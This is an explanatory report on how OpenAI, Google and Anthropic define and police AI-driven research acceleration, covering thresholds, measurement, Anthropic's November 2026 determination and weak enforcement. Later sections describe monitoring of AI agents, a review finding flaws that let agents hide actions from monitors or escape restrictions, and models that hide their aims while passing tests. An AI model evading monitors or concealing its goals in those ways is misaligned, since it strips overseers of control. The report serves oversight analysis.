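Anthropic's plan for itself does not specify a security level. Anthropic will complete several "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to protect models against the best-resourced attackers. It will also keep full logs of all critical work on AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The rest of the plan covers testing its models' alignment, improving the search for ways to bypass their safeguards, and producing risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

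Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by 2 April 2026, seven months before it declared the threshold met. Starting early makes sense for work that takes years, but a research project doesn't protect any weights until it produces something the company can install. Meanwhile, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it applies because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The policy commits Anthropic to more in certain circumstances that depend on its rivals, but otherwise the company can pass the research threshold without having to reach SL4.

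### The thresholds compared

| Company and level | What meets it | Required or recommended security | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's High standard, with no RAND level | None specific to AI research |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A Critical standard that OpenAI has yet to specify | Halt development until it has done so |
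| Google, acceleration level 1 | Has substantially sped up AI progress through actual use | SL3, recommended | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation level 1 | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4, recommended for the whole field | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Can replace all researchers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles with AI as a plausible major cause | No fixed level for Anthropic; roughly SL4 recommended for the industry | Security research, full logging, alignment tests, outside review of risk reports |

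The definitions of full automation are more alike than the other definitions, but they differ on cost. If a company spends $500 million a year on researchers, an AI system that does all their work for $2 billion would meet Anthropic's test but fail Google's, which requires roughly equal cost. OpenAI's definition, which describes a superhuman research agent, sets no cost limit. A higher cost limit gives earlier warning, because the first systems able to do the work may be very expensive and become cheaper later.

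Anthropic can declare its threshold met because it expects progress to double, but Google's lower threshold requires the acceleration to have already happened. Strong security takes a long time to install, so acting on a forecast is more useful. However, a forecast is also easier for a company to get wrong and harder for anyone else to check.

Thresholds for AI research are less common at other companies. Amazon's 2025 framework had a threshold for automated AI research, and Microsoft's included such research in a broader category of autonomous abilities. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered misuse and loss of control, but neither had a separate threshold for automated research. None of the twelve policies METR counted in December 2025 came from a company based in mainland China. Companies revise these documents often, so some of this may have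 changed during 2026.

### An example: from 20 weeks to 10, then 4

A hypothetical laboratory took 20 weeks to produce each new generation of models in 2024. In this example, every generation is an equal step forward, and AI research accounts for any speed-up. The laboratory has never produced a generation in less than 20 weeks without AI, and would still need 20 weeks if it stopped using AI now.

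When the laboratory needs only 10 weeks, it makes two years' progress in one year. This meets Anthropic's threshold, provided the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. It very probably meets Google's acceleration level too, because a doubling is hard to call less than substantial. OpenAI's High level is less certain because it depends on how much help each researcher gets, but a laboratory that has doubled its pace through AI has very likely reached it. The laboratory is still far from the speed OpenAI requires for its Critical level.

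Its duties depend on whose framework it follows:

- Under OpenAI's, it needs the High security standard and can continue development.
- Under Google's, it should protect the weights to SL3 or justify some other level as adequate. It also needs a safety case before it uses the model to automate more research.
- Under Anthropic's, it must carry out the company's plan for security research, monitoring and reports. SL4 is the recommendation for the industry.

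When a generation takes 4 weeks, the laboratory is working at five times its 2024 pace. This matches the speed in OpenAI's Critical definition, but the laboratory meets the lagging indicator only after sustaining that speed for several months. OpenAI's framework then requires it to halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards. Google's framework still recommends SL3 unless AI can also do a whole team's work at similar cost. Anthropic has no higher threshold, so the laboratory's duties are the same at 4 weeks as at 10.

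*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about three years of progress would build up during the several months before OpenAI had to act. That figure depends on what "several" means. At five times the normal pace, three years' progress takes a little over seven months. If OpenAI acted after three months, it would have made 15 months' progress, which is still three generations of models. In either case, the halt would come after OpenAI had trained the models it was worried about.

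A laboratory could also stay just below the required speed. If each generation took 5 weeks, it would be working at four times its 2024 pace without meeting the lagging indicator. OpenAI's other definition, the superhuman research agent, might cover this case, but only if the company recognised that it had such an agent. The LessWrong critique proposes instead that development halt once an independent body finds that a model can complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That would give earlier notice than a measure of the laboratory's own pace, although a model may manage long tasks in a test without speeding up real research by the same amount.

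The results also depend on how the laboratory sped up and how fast it had been before. If it had reached 10 weeks entirely by buying more chips, it would meet none of the tests based on speed, because all three companies require AI to have contributed. If it had instead once produced three generations in a row at 15 weeks each, without significant help from AI, Anthropic would require twice that pace, or 7.5 weeks per generation, and the laboratory at 10 weeks would no longer meet that test. OpenAI's threshold would stay at 4 weeks, because OpenAI always measures from 2024.

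## How a company judges that the threshold has been reached

Companies can't directly calculate how much AI has sped up their research, because they can't run a second copy of themselves without AI for comparison. Instead, they test what their models can do, ask staff how much the models help, record how much of the work AI does, and measure how quickly new models improve on old ones. Anthropic used all of these methods in 2026, and the results gave very different impressions of how much AI had sped up its research.

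### Tests of research tasks

A company can give a model a task from AI research, such as making a training program run faster, and compare the result with what a skilled person achieves. Such tests give early warning because the company can run them before anyone has used the model for research. They are most informative when the model fails, because a model that can't do a short, well-defined task is not about to replace a research team. A model that succeeds may still be unable to choose a promising direction or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

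Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure. The LessWrong commenter wunan pointed out in *wunan's shortform* that Anthropic had reported in one system card that all its tests of AI research were close to saturation, meaning its models scored near the maximum. Beyond that point, a company can't use the tests to tell whether a new model is slightly or far better than the last, or to rule anything out. Outside evaluators have had trouble too. METR, for example, did not consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

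OpenAI also based its September 2026 claim to have a "research intern" on the ability to carry out well-defined tasks. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The claim does not show whether OpenAI has reached its High level, which depends on how much a model helps every researcher. A researcher who can run twenty agents at once may get as much done as with one good engineer, even if each agent often needs help and is a poor substitute for a mid-career engineer.

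A company that watches only for full automation can also miss a large speed-up that comes sooner. METR (2026) raised this objection in May, when it reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's periodic report on the risks its models pose. By October, Anthropic's staff were telling METR that their research advanced mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. A company's research can therefore speed up greatly even when its models are far from able to replace a researcher.

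### Staff estimates

Researchers can estimate how much more they get done with AI than without it, and they often report large gains. In the system card that wunan discusses, heavy users of the model reported a median gain of 2 times and an average of more than 3, so some must have reported very large gains. By October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

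METR treated the October figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees had answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, without much thought, and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR had taken a similar view of the staff survey in the February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the detail and framing of the questions, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

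It is hard to judge how much AI speeds up research, even for someone trying to answer honestly. Suppose a researcher asks Claude for thirty charts of an experiment and gets them in ten minutes. Drawing all thirty by hand would have taken two days, but without Claude the researcher would have drawn only the three that mattered. Counting the full two days as time saved would greatly exaggerate the gain.

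Repeated surveys are more useful than single ones. If the same people answer the same question twice and the average doubles, something has probably changed, even if both figures are far too high. That may only be the respondents' enthusiasm, so a company would also want to see a change in other records.

### The share of the work that AI does

A company can measure some of its automation by counting. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Claude accounted for more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026. Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how far Claude is in charge of each piece of research. In September, it put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. This figure could change because the models judge the work differently, even if Claude's role stays the same.

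Neither percentage is a measure of speed. To turn a share of the work into a speed-up, let f be the share of the original working time that AI makes faster, and let s be how many times faster it becomes. If a project used to take one year, the unaided part still takes 1 − f years and the aided part now takes f/s years. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

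Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine. If AI does half the work of a one-year project ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If AI does that half instantly, the project still takes half a year. A company therefore cannot double its pace until AI has taken over at least half of the work, however fast AI does its part.

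| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 12 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.71 | 10 |

If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and gave no other help, the company would work only 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. Claude's share of the code also has to be converted into a speed-up. If writing code once took up 30% of researchers' time and Claude now does nine-tenths of it instantly, AI has removed 27% of their work, which makes them 37% faster.

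Staff could also be right that they work 12 times as fast even if the company only doubles its pace. Under the formula, this would happen if the 12-fold gain applied to about 55% of the work and the rest took as long as before, for instance because researchers were waiting for experiments to finish.

Anthropic's threshold can require more than this. In the policy's example, computing power grows at its usual rate, so methods have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. For that to happen, AI would have to take over at least two-thirds of the work on methods, even if it did its share instantly.

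In practice, people change what they do when part of their work gets faster, and the formula doesn't account for this. Thomas Kwa, who notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, considers researchers who spend half their time on something other than code. If that half is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the code they produce. A company whose code output has grown far more than this must have changed the kind of work it does, and the additional code may be less valuable. One participant in the same discussion described a team that could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

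### The pace of new models

Anthropic combines each model's scores on many tests into a single number, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. A steeper rise in these numbers over time means faster progress. This measure is closer to what the threshold describes than measures based on code or opinions, but it is a lagging indicator, because researchers have already finished the work on a model by the time it gets a high score.

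METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest outside examination of this trend. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

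The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9 when METR analysed the data in other ways. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate improvement in other work because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

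Some of the evidence came from unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi observes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

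Google's acceleration threshold requires it to compare its pace with historical rates, so it would face the same choices about which models to count and which years to treat as normal.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company that doubles its pace must still work out whether AI was the cause. In the same year, it may have hired hundreds of people, bought more chips, found better training data or had a very good idea. METR was confident that it could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but it considered AI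 a key reason the faster pace had continued.

These judgements could decide whether Anthropic has met its threshold, which requires double the pace it would have predicted without significant help from AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18, and the new pace is only about 1.6 times that. Anthropic would be just short of doubling if it compared the new pace with the old trend, but well short if it included its other improvements in the baseline. At a pace of 2.8, the top of METR's interval, it would meet the threshold on either comparison.

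Even this calculation is too simple, because it treats the causes as separate. More chips let a company run more copies of its model as researchers, and better AI researchers get more out of each chip. If a company doubles its chips and its models improve in the same year, part of the gain comes from the combination, and there is no single correct way to divide that part between the two causes. A company could learn more by having some teams work without AI for a few months, but that would be expensive, and those teams would still benefit from tools and ideas that other teams had produced with AI.

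A company can also choose to go slower than its models allow. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei compared AI progress to a driver who used to go at 60 miles per hour and could now go at 200. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he told CNBC Anthropic had chosen to drive at perhaps 90 and use the surplus to build its models in the right way. Taken literally, 90 is less than double the old speed, while 200 is more than triple. A measure of the company's pace would then understate what its models could do for a thief who used them at full speed.

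### The cost of waiting for proof

A company keeps making progress while it measures how fast it is progressing. OpenAI's lagging indicator for its Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If "several" means six, the company makes 5 × 6 = 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it meets the indicator and has to halt.

That calculation starts when the company reaches full speed, but the company would probably speed up gradually before then. If its pace rose steadily from the 2024 rate to five times that rate over one year, it would average three times the 2024 rate and make three years of progress before the six months began. By the time the indicator applied, it would have made five and a half years of progress in 18 months.

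The May 2026 LessWrong critique of OpenAI's red line objects to this delay. OpenAI's leading indicator partly answers the objection, because the company would have to halt as soon as it had a superhuman research-scientist agent, whatever its pace of progress. But progress could become five times as fast before such an agent existed. By the formula above, a company whose AI did 80% of the work almost instantly would reach that speed while people still did the other 20%. If that 20% were the choice of research directions, OpenAI might never have a single agent that it recognised as a superhuman scientist, and only the lagging indicator would apply.

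Anthropic's threshold requires a smaller speed-up, but the company faces the same difficulty. Its August risk report covered models up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the report's section on automated research almost four months after that date, on 5 November. At twice the old pace, Anthropic would have made more than seven months of progress by then. In its first share prospectus, on 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic's policy allows for the problem by accepting a forecast of doubled progress.

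### Anthropic's determination in November 2026

Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. The public version of its August risk report stated that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than 2. METR read the private version and calculated that its figures implied 1.97, so the public statement was true but gave little idea of how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it had not.

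In September, Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi notes. Ajeya Cotra of METR was less cautious than most of her colleagues. After reading METR's November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced its change of position in documents for investors, as it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It warned in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. The warning concerned future models, and the company said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

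Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and judged in the system card that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. The next day, in the amendment that set a price of $70 to $78 a share, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed the sentence about current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

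Zinner points out that the two documents can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Anthropic assessed one model in the card, whereas its determination in the filing was about where the company's research was heading. A declaration of this kind serves its purpose of giving time to prepare, but it is less helpful to someone deciding which weights to guard most closely, because Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It also withheld its forecasts from METR's published assessment, so readers cannot check the reasoning.

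Selling shares gave Anthropic mixed incentives. Investors may like to hear that each version of Claude helps to build the next, which the company's prospectus called a "virtuous cycle". But *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk is some reason to believe that Anthropic made the determination in good faith, though its forecast could still be wrong.

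### How critics responded

The news drew wider attention on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The newspaper's headline linked the company's advances to new safety fears.

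The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on the same day. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The statement does not mention the threshold. At least 80 people had signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as campaigners for slower AI development and people who want it to go faster.

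The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, cited METR's finding and the prospectus together in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) as evidence that a loop of self-improvement was "in full swing". The statement quoted Anthropic's wording of 2 November, that it might soon meet its threshold, although the company had replaced this with a firm determination eight days before the statement was published. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

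METR's evidence supports part of this criticism. Anthropic is moving faster, probably in large part because of AI, and it kept doing so while Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But the institute defines recursive self-improvement as AI that can build itself, and METR found that human researchers were still in charge and used the models mostly as assistants. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

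### What Anthropic had to do next

The determination brought into effect Anthropic's existing plan for security research, alignment tests and full records of critical work. It did not require the company to stop training models or to reach a particular security level. The records are meant to help catch spies and also to help the company keep track of work done by Claude. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude does more of the work, the company may lose sight of processes that then become hard for any person or group to understand and control.

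Anthropic completed one part of the plan on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. It had promised to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties run on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September. This work should make it harder for customers to misuse Claude, but it does nothing to prevent theft of the model's weights.

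Other consequences were still undecided in November. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would report further. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, the company's own analysis of its pace within weeks and new steps on safety and security. Anthropic was also considering changes to its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. The company did not expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

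The most substantial step to protect weights was not part of the plan. At the end of November, Amodei published a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Tech Trenches reports that he used it to announce that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of the weights. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, citing protection against theft as one reason. It had therefore decided to delay a model to improve security at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met.

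## What the frameworks leave unspecified or unenforced

Anthropic's policy did not require it to delay its next model. It chose to, and different managers could have gone ahead. A framework matters most when a company would rather not follow it, and five questions help show whether it would still constrain the company then. Has the company described each safeguard clearly enough for anyone to tell whether it is in place? Will the safeguard be ready by the time a model needs it? Can the company exempt itself from its promises? Does anyone outside the company check whether it keeps them? Do the rules cover models that only employees use?

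In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes did more than their frameworks required. They deserve credit for this, but outsiders can't rely on them to do it again because neither company promised to.

### Vague standards

OpenAI's framework is least specific about the Critical level. The company promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards for that level, but it sets no minimum for them. It also promises that the safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, and its own leaders decide what is sufficient.

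OpenAI uses the same phrase for the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique by the blog ailabwatch, objects that the phrase would suit any dangerous ability at any level, because no one could ask a company to do more than reduce a risk sufficiently. OpenAI plans to choose a measure and a passing score for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include the scores.

The vagueness matters most for a model that might act against the company's wishes. OpenAI lists five arguments that could show such a model is safe: it can't carry out tasks alone, its values are sound, it reliably follows instructions, people and other AI systems would catch it in time, or it lacks the access it would need. One argument may be enough. ailabwatch is most worried about the arguments from values and instructions, because OpenAI would support them largely by observing how models behave.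 A model that hid its aims could behave well almost all the time. If it took a harmful action on average once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks would have a 99% chance of showing no harmful actions, but a million tasks at the company would include about ten.

Google is more specific about security because it names RAND levels, but it adopts only their goals. Two experts could therefore look at the same data centre and disagree about whether it meets SL3, with no list from Google to settle the disagreement. Google defends this approach by quoting RAND's warning that the lists of measures are not a complete standard, which is fair because a fixed list would soon be out of date. Google also says that an "appropriate governance function" must approve the remaining risk, but does not name it.

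In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic largely replaced its graded safety levels, which came with required protections, with a promise to make a strong argument that its models are safe. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic both makes the argument and judges whether it is strong. The old levels were useful to outsiders because they bound the company. If a required protection became expensive, Anthropic had to pay for it or admit that it had broken its word.

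The companies reply that the science is young. Google says its framework is based on early research and expects it to change substantially. When OpenAI published guidelines for safer training in September 2026, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said they were hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

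This reply is convincing for alignment, since there is no accepted way to prove how a model will behave when nothing indicates that it is being monitored, but much less so for protection against theft. RAND published its security levels in 2024, and a company needs no new science to state which attackers it expects its defences to stop. ailabwatch asks OpenAI to do this and notes that Anthropic already had.

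### Standards that arrive late

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August it promised to revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra as its first Critical model, and two days later it released the model broadly (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new framework during those four weeks. Instead, it described its safeguards in blog posts after it had built the model.

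OpenAI acted before it was certain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The trigger therefore changed what OpenAI did, even though this set its research back somewhat. But the company was still building the protections when it needed them. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused because engineers had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

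The new monitoring also required a lot of computing power. One set of detectors examines the model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a company running a model on 100,000 chips would need another 20,000 for monitoring, and would have to take them from research if it had not planned for them.

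When OpenAI announced the rewrite, it admitted that the framework had aged, saying it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the existing document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, writes that most of the framework dates to December 2023. That understates the April 2025 revision, which changed the categories, the thresholds and the rules for judging safeguards. But when OpenAI wrote that revision, it believed that its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was pausing work on a model because of what the model might do.

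OpenAI sees the same history as a success. It published its first framework well before models had such abilities, and it says the framework guided it through an earlier change in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to pause and assess the situation, but it did not specify which safeguards to build next, and it still doesn't for AI research. Some of Astra's controls, such as stronger encryption of the weights, would also protect a research model against theft. They would help less if research moved too fast for people to oversee, which is the danger OpenAI describes at its Critical research level.

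Google has a similar problem with timing. It may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific protections, so that it can account for the threats at that time. For early warning, it sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the real ones. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the real threshold and plans a response. If Google considers the risk acceptable and the real threshold still distant, it may just move the alert threshold. The early warning could give Google time to add software controls or restrict access, but probably not to install new hardware.

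Anthropic has the clearest example of safeguards planned in advance and then put into use. It published its plans for ASL-3 protections in October 2024 and activated the protections in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the range of insiders that the security standard had to stop, and disclosed the change on its policy page. Even when disclosed, a change like this can make it easier for a company to meet its deadline.

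### Ways out of a promise

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy and withdrew its 2023 pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind. This is the best-known retreat from a safety framework. thezvi reads the new version as still committing Anthropic to hold back if it is ahead of its rivals. On this reading, if rivals have strong safety measures, Anthropic plans to at least match them, but it will not accept a delay if it fails to do so despite considerable effort.

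Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. The careful company would lose its influence over the technology, and the public would face the same dangers from its competitors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards partly to solve this kind of collective-action problem.

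The argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security. A company that stops training may fall behind within months, whereas one that guards its weights better can keep competing at a higher cost. The argument also depends on who is ahead, which is hard to know when companies keep their newest models to themselves, so a developer that sincerely intends to pause if it leads may never be confident that it is leading.

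thezvi accepts that a company can have both its own plans and recommendations for the whole industry, but objects to how Anthropic uses the distinction. If the recommendations describe what would keep the public safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough. thezvi also cites the commentator Peter Wildeford, who argues that if Anthropic fails to follow the rules it wants for everyone, at least while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-regulation has largely failed.

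A pledge to pause also forces a company to prepare for a pause. It has to work out which training runs it could stop, what it would tell customers and how it would survive the lost revenue. thezvi worries that Anthropic no longer has a reason to maintain its ability to pause. Some people also relied on the promise when making important decisions that they cannot easily reverse now.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, and it paused later that year. But any company can pause, with or without a policy. The old pledge was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to continue development.

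Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and publishes a log of changes. This is better than changing the rules quietly, and some revisions have made the policy stricter, but the company's review of its first year shows the weakness of the approach. Anthropic reported that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff wanted more time to get the best performance out of the model. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also admitted that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. It changed the margin requirement to reflect what it could measure.

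These lapses were small, Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, and its reasons for the changes were sensible. But a rule does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it after breaking it, and a bigger failure might lead to the same response.

Google's and OpenAI's frameworks both let the company use weaker protection because of what its rivals do, though in different ways. Google can treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. It can also accept less security if it decides that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

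OpenAI's exception is narrower. It applies when another developer releases or develops a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm this, find that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

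The difference matters if several companies adopt the same rule. Google's rule lets two companies match each other, so if one cuts its security the other can follow, whereas OpenAI's doesn't let either go below the other. ailabwatch, which is otherwise harsh about OpenAI's framework, thinks this part is good but doubts that OpenAI would stay ahead of its rival. Both rules also depend on facts that are hard to obtain, because companies publish little about how well they guard their weights and even less about models they have not released.

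A careless rival is a weaker excuse for poor security than it may seem. Suppose two companies have equally good research models. In a given year, the first has a 10% chance of losing its weights to a thief and the second has a 30% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%

If the first company relaxes its security to match the second, the chance becomes:

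1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

The public is worse off, even though one model was already poorly guarded. The increase in risk would be smaller if the same thieves targeted both companies, because they would try the less secure one first. It would disappear only if someone had already leaked an equally good model. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out the change in this example, while Google's wording could allow it.

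Google says that strict security does little for society unless the whole field adopts it, so rivals' weak security could excuse weaker protection of a research model's weights. Google is more careful about how people use the model. When it decides whether a model that helps with weapons or hacking is safe to use, it may consider that other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. It does not list that consideration for research models.

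A company can also depart from its framework through an ordinary management decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and can reject its advice, decide without it, and accept whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. ailabwatch doubts that the group or the board would object, or would succeed if they did. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

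### Outside checks

OpenAI's first framework promised that qualified, independent outsiders would audit its test results. The second promises outside testing only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. ailabwatch calls the second promise weaker but more honest, because it thinks OpenAI ignored the first. Google may consult outside experts and governments when it considers this appropriate. If a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

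Anthropic's written policy goes further. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold it to its public mission, the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. METR's review of the August report showed how useful this can be, since METR learned from the private version how close Anthropic was to its threshold. But the reviews follow the reports, which come every three to six months. thezvi expects many of them to arrive too late to affect a release, and would prefer an outside review every time.

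OpenAI allowed a closer inspection between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all the permissions of the employee using them.

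The review is strong evidence that outsiders can find faults a company's own staff missed. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Companies have reason to be careful, because an evaluator who works inside one company might carry its secrets to another.

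There is even less public evidence about how well the companies guard their weights. Neither OpenAI nor Google states in its framework which RAND level it has reached, although Google notes that its security may often exceed the levels it recommends. Outsiders can learn from Anthropic's ASL-3 standard which attackers the company means to stop, but not whether it would succeed. OpenAI has promised public summaries of outside audits, but ailabwatch would like more informative evidence, such as a statement that skilled testers tried a particular attack and failed. It adds that OpenAI has declined to disclose security incidents in the past, and that the theft of internal messages in early 2023 became public only later.

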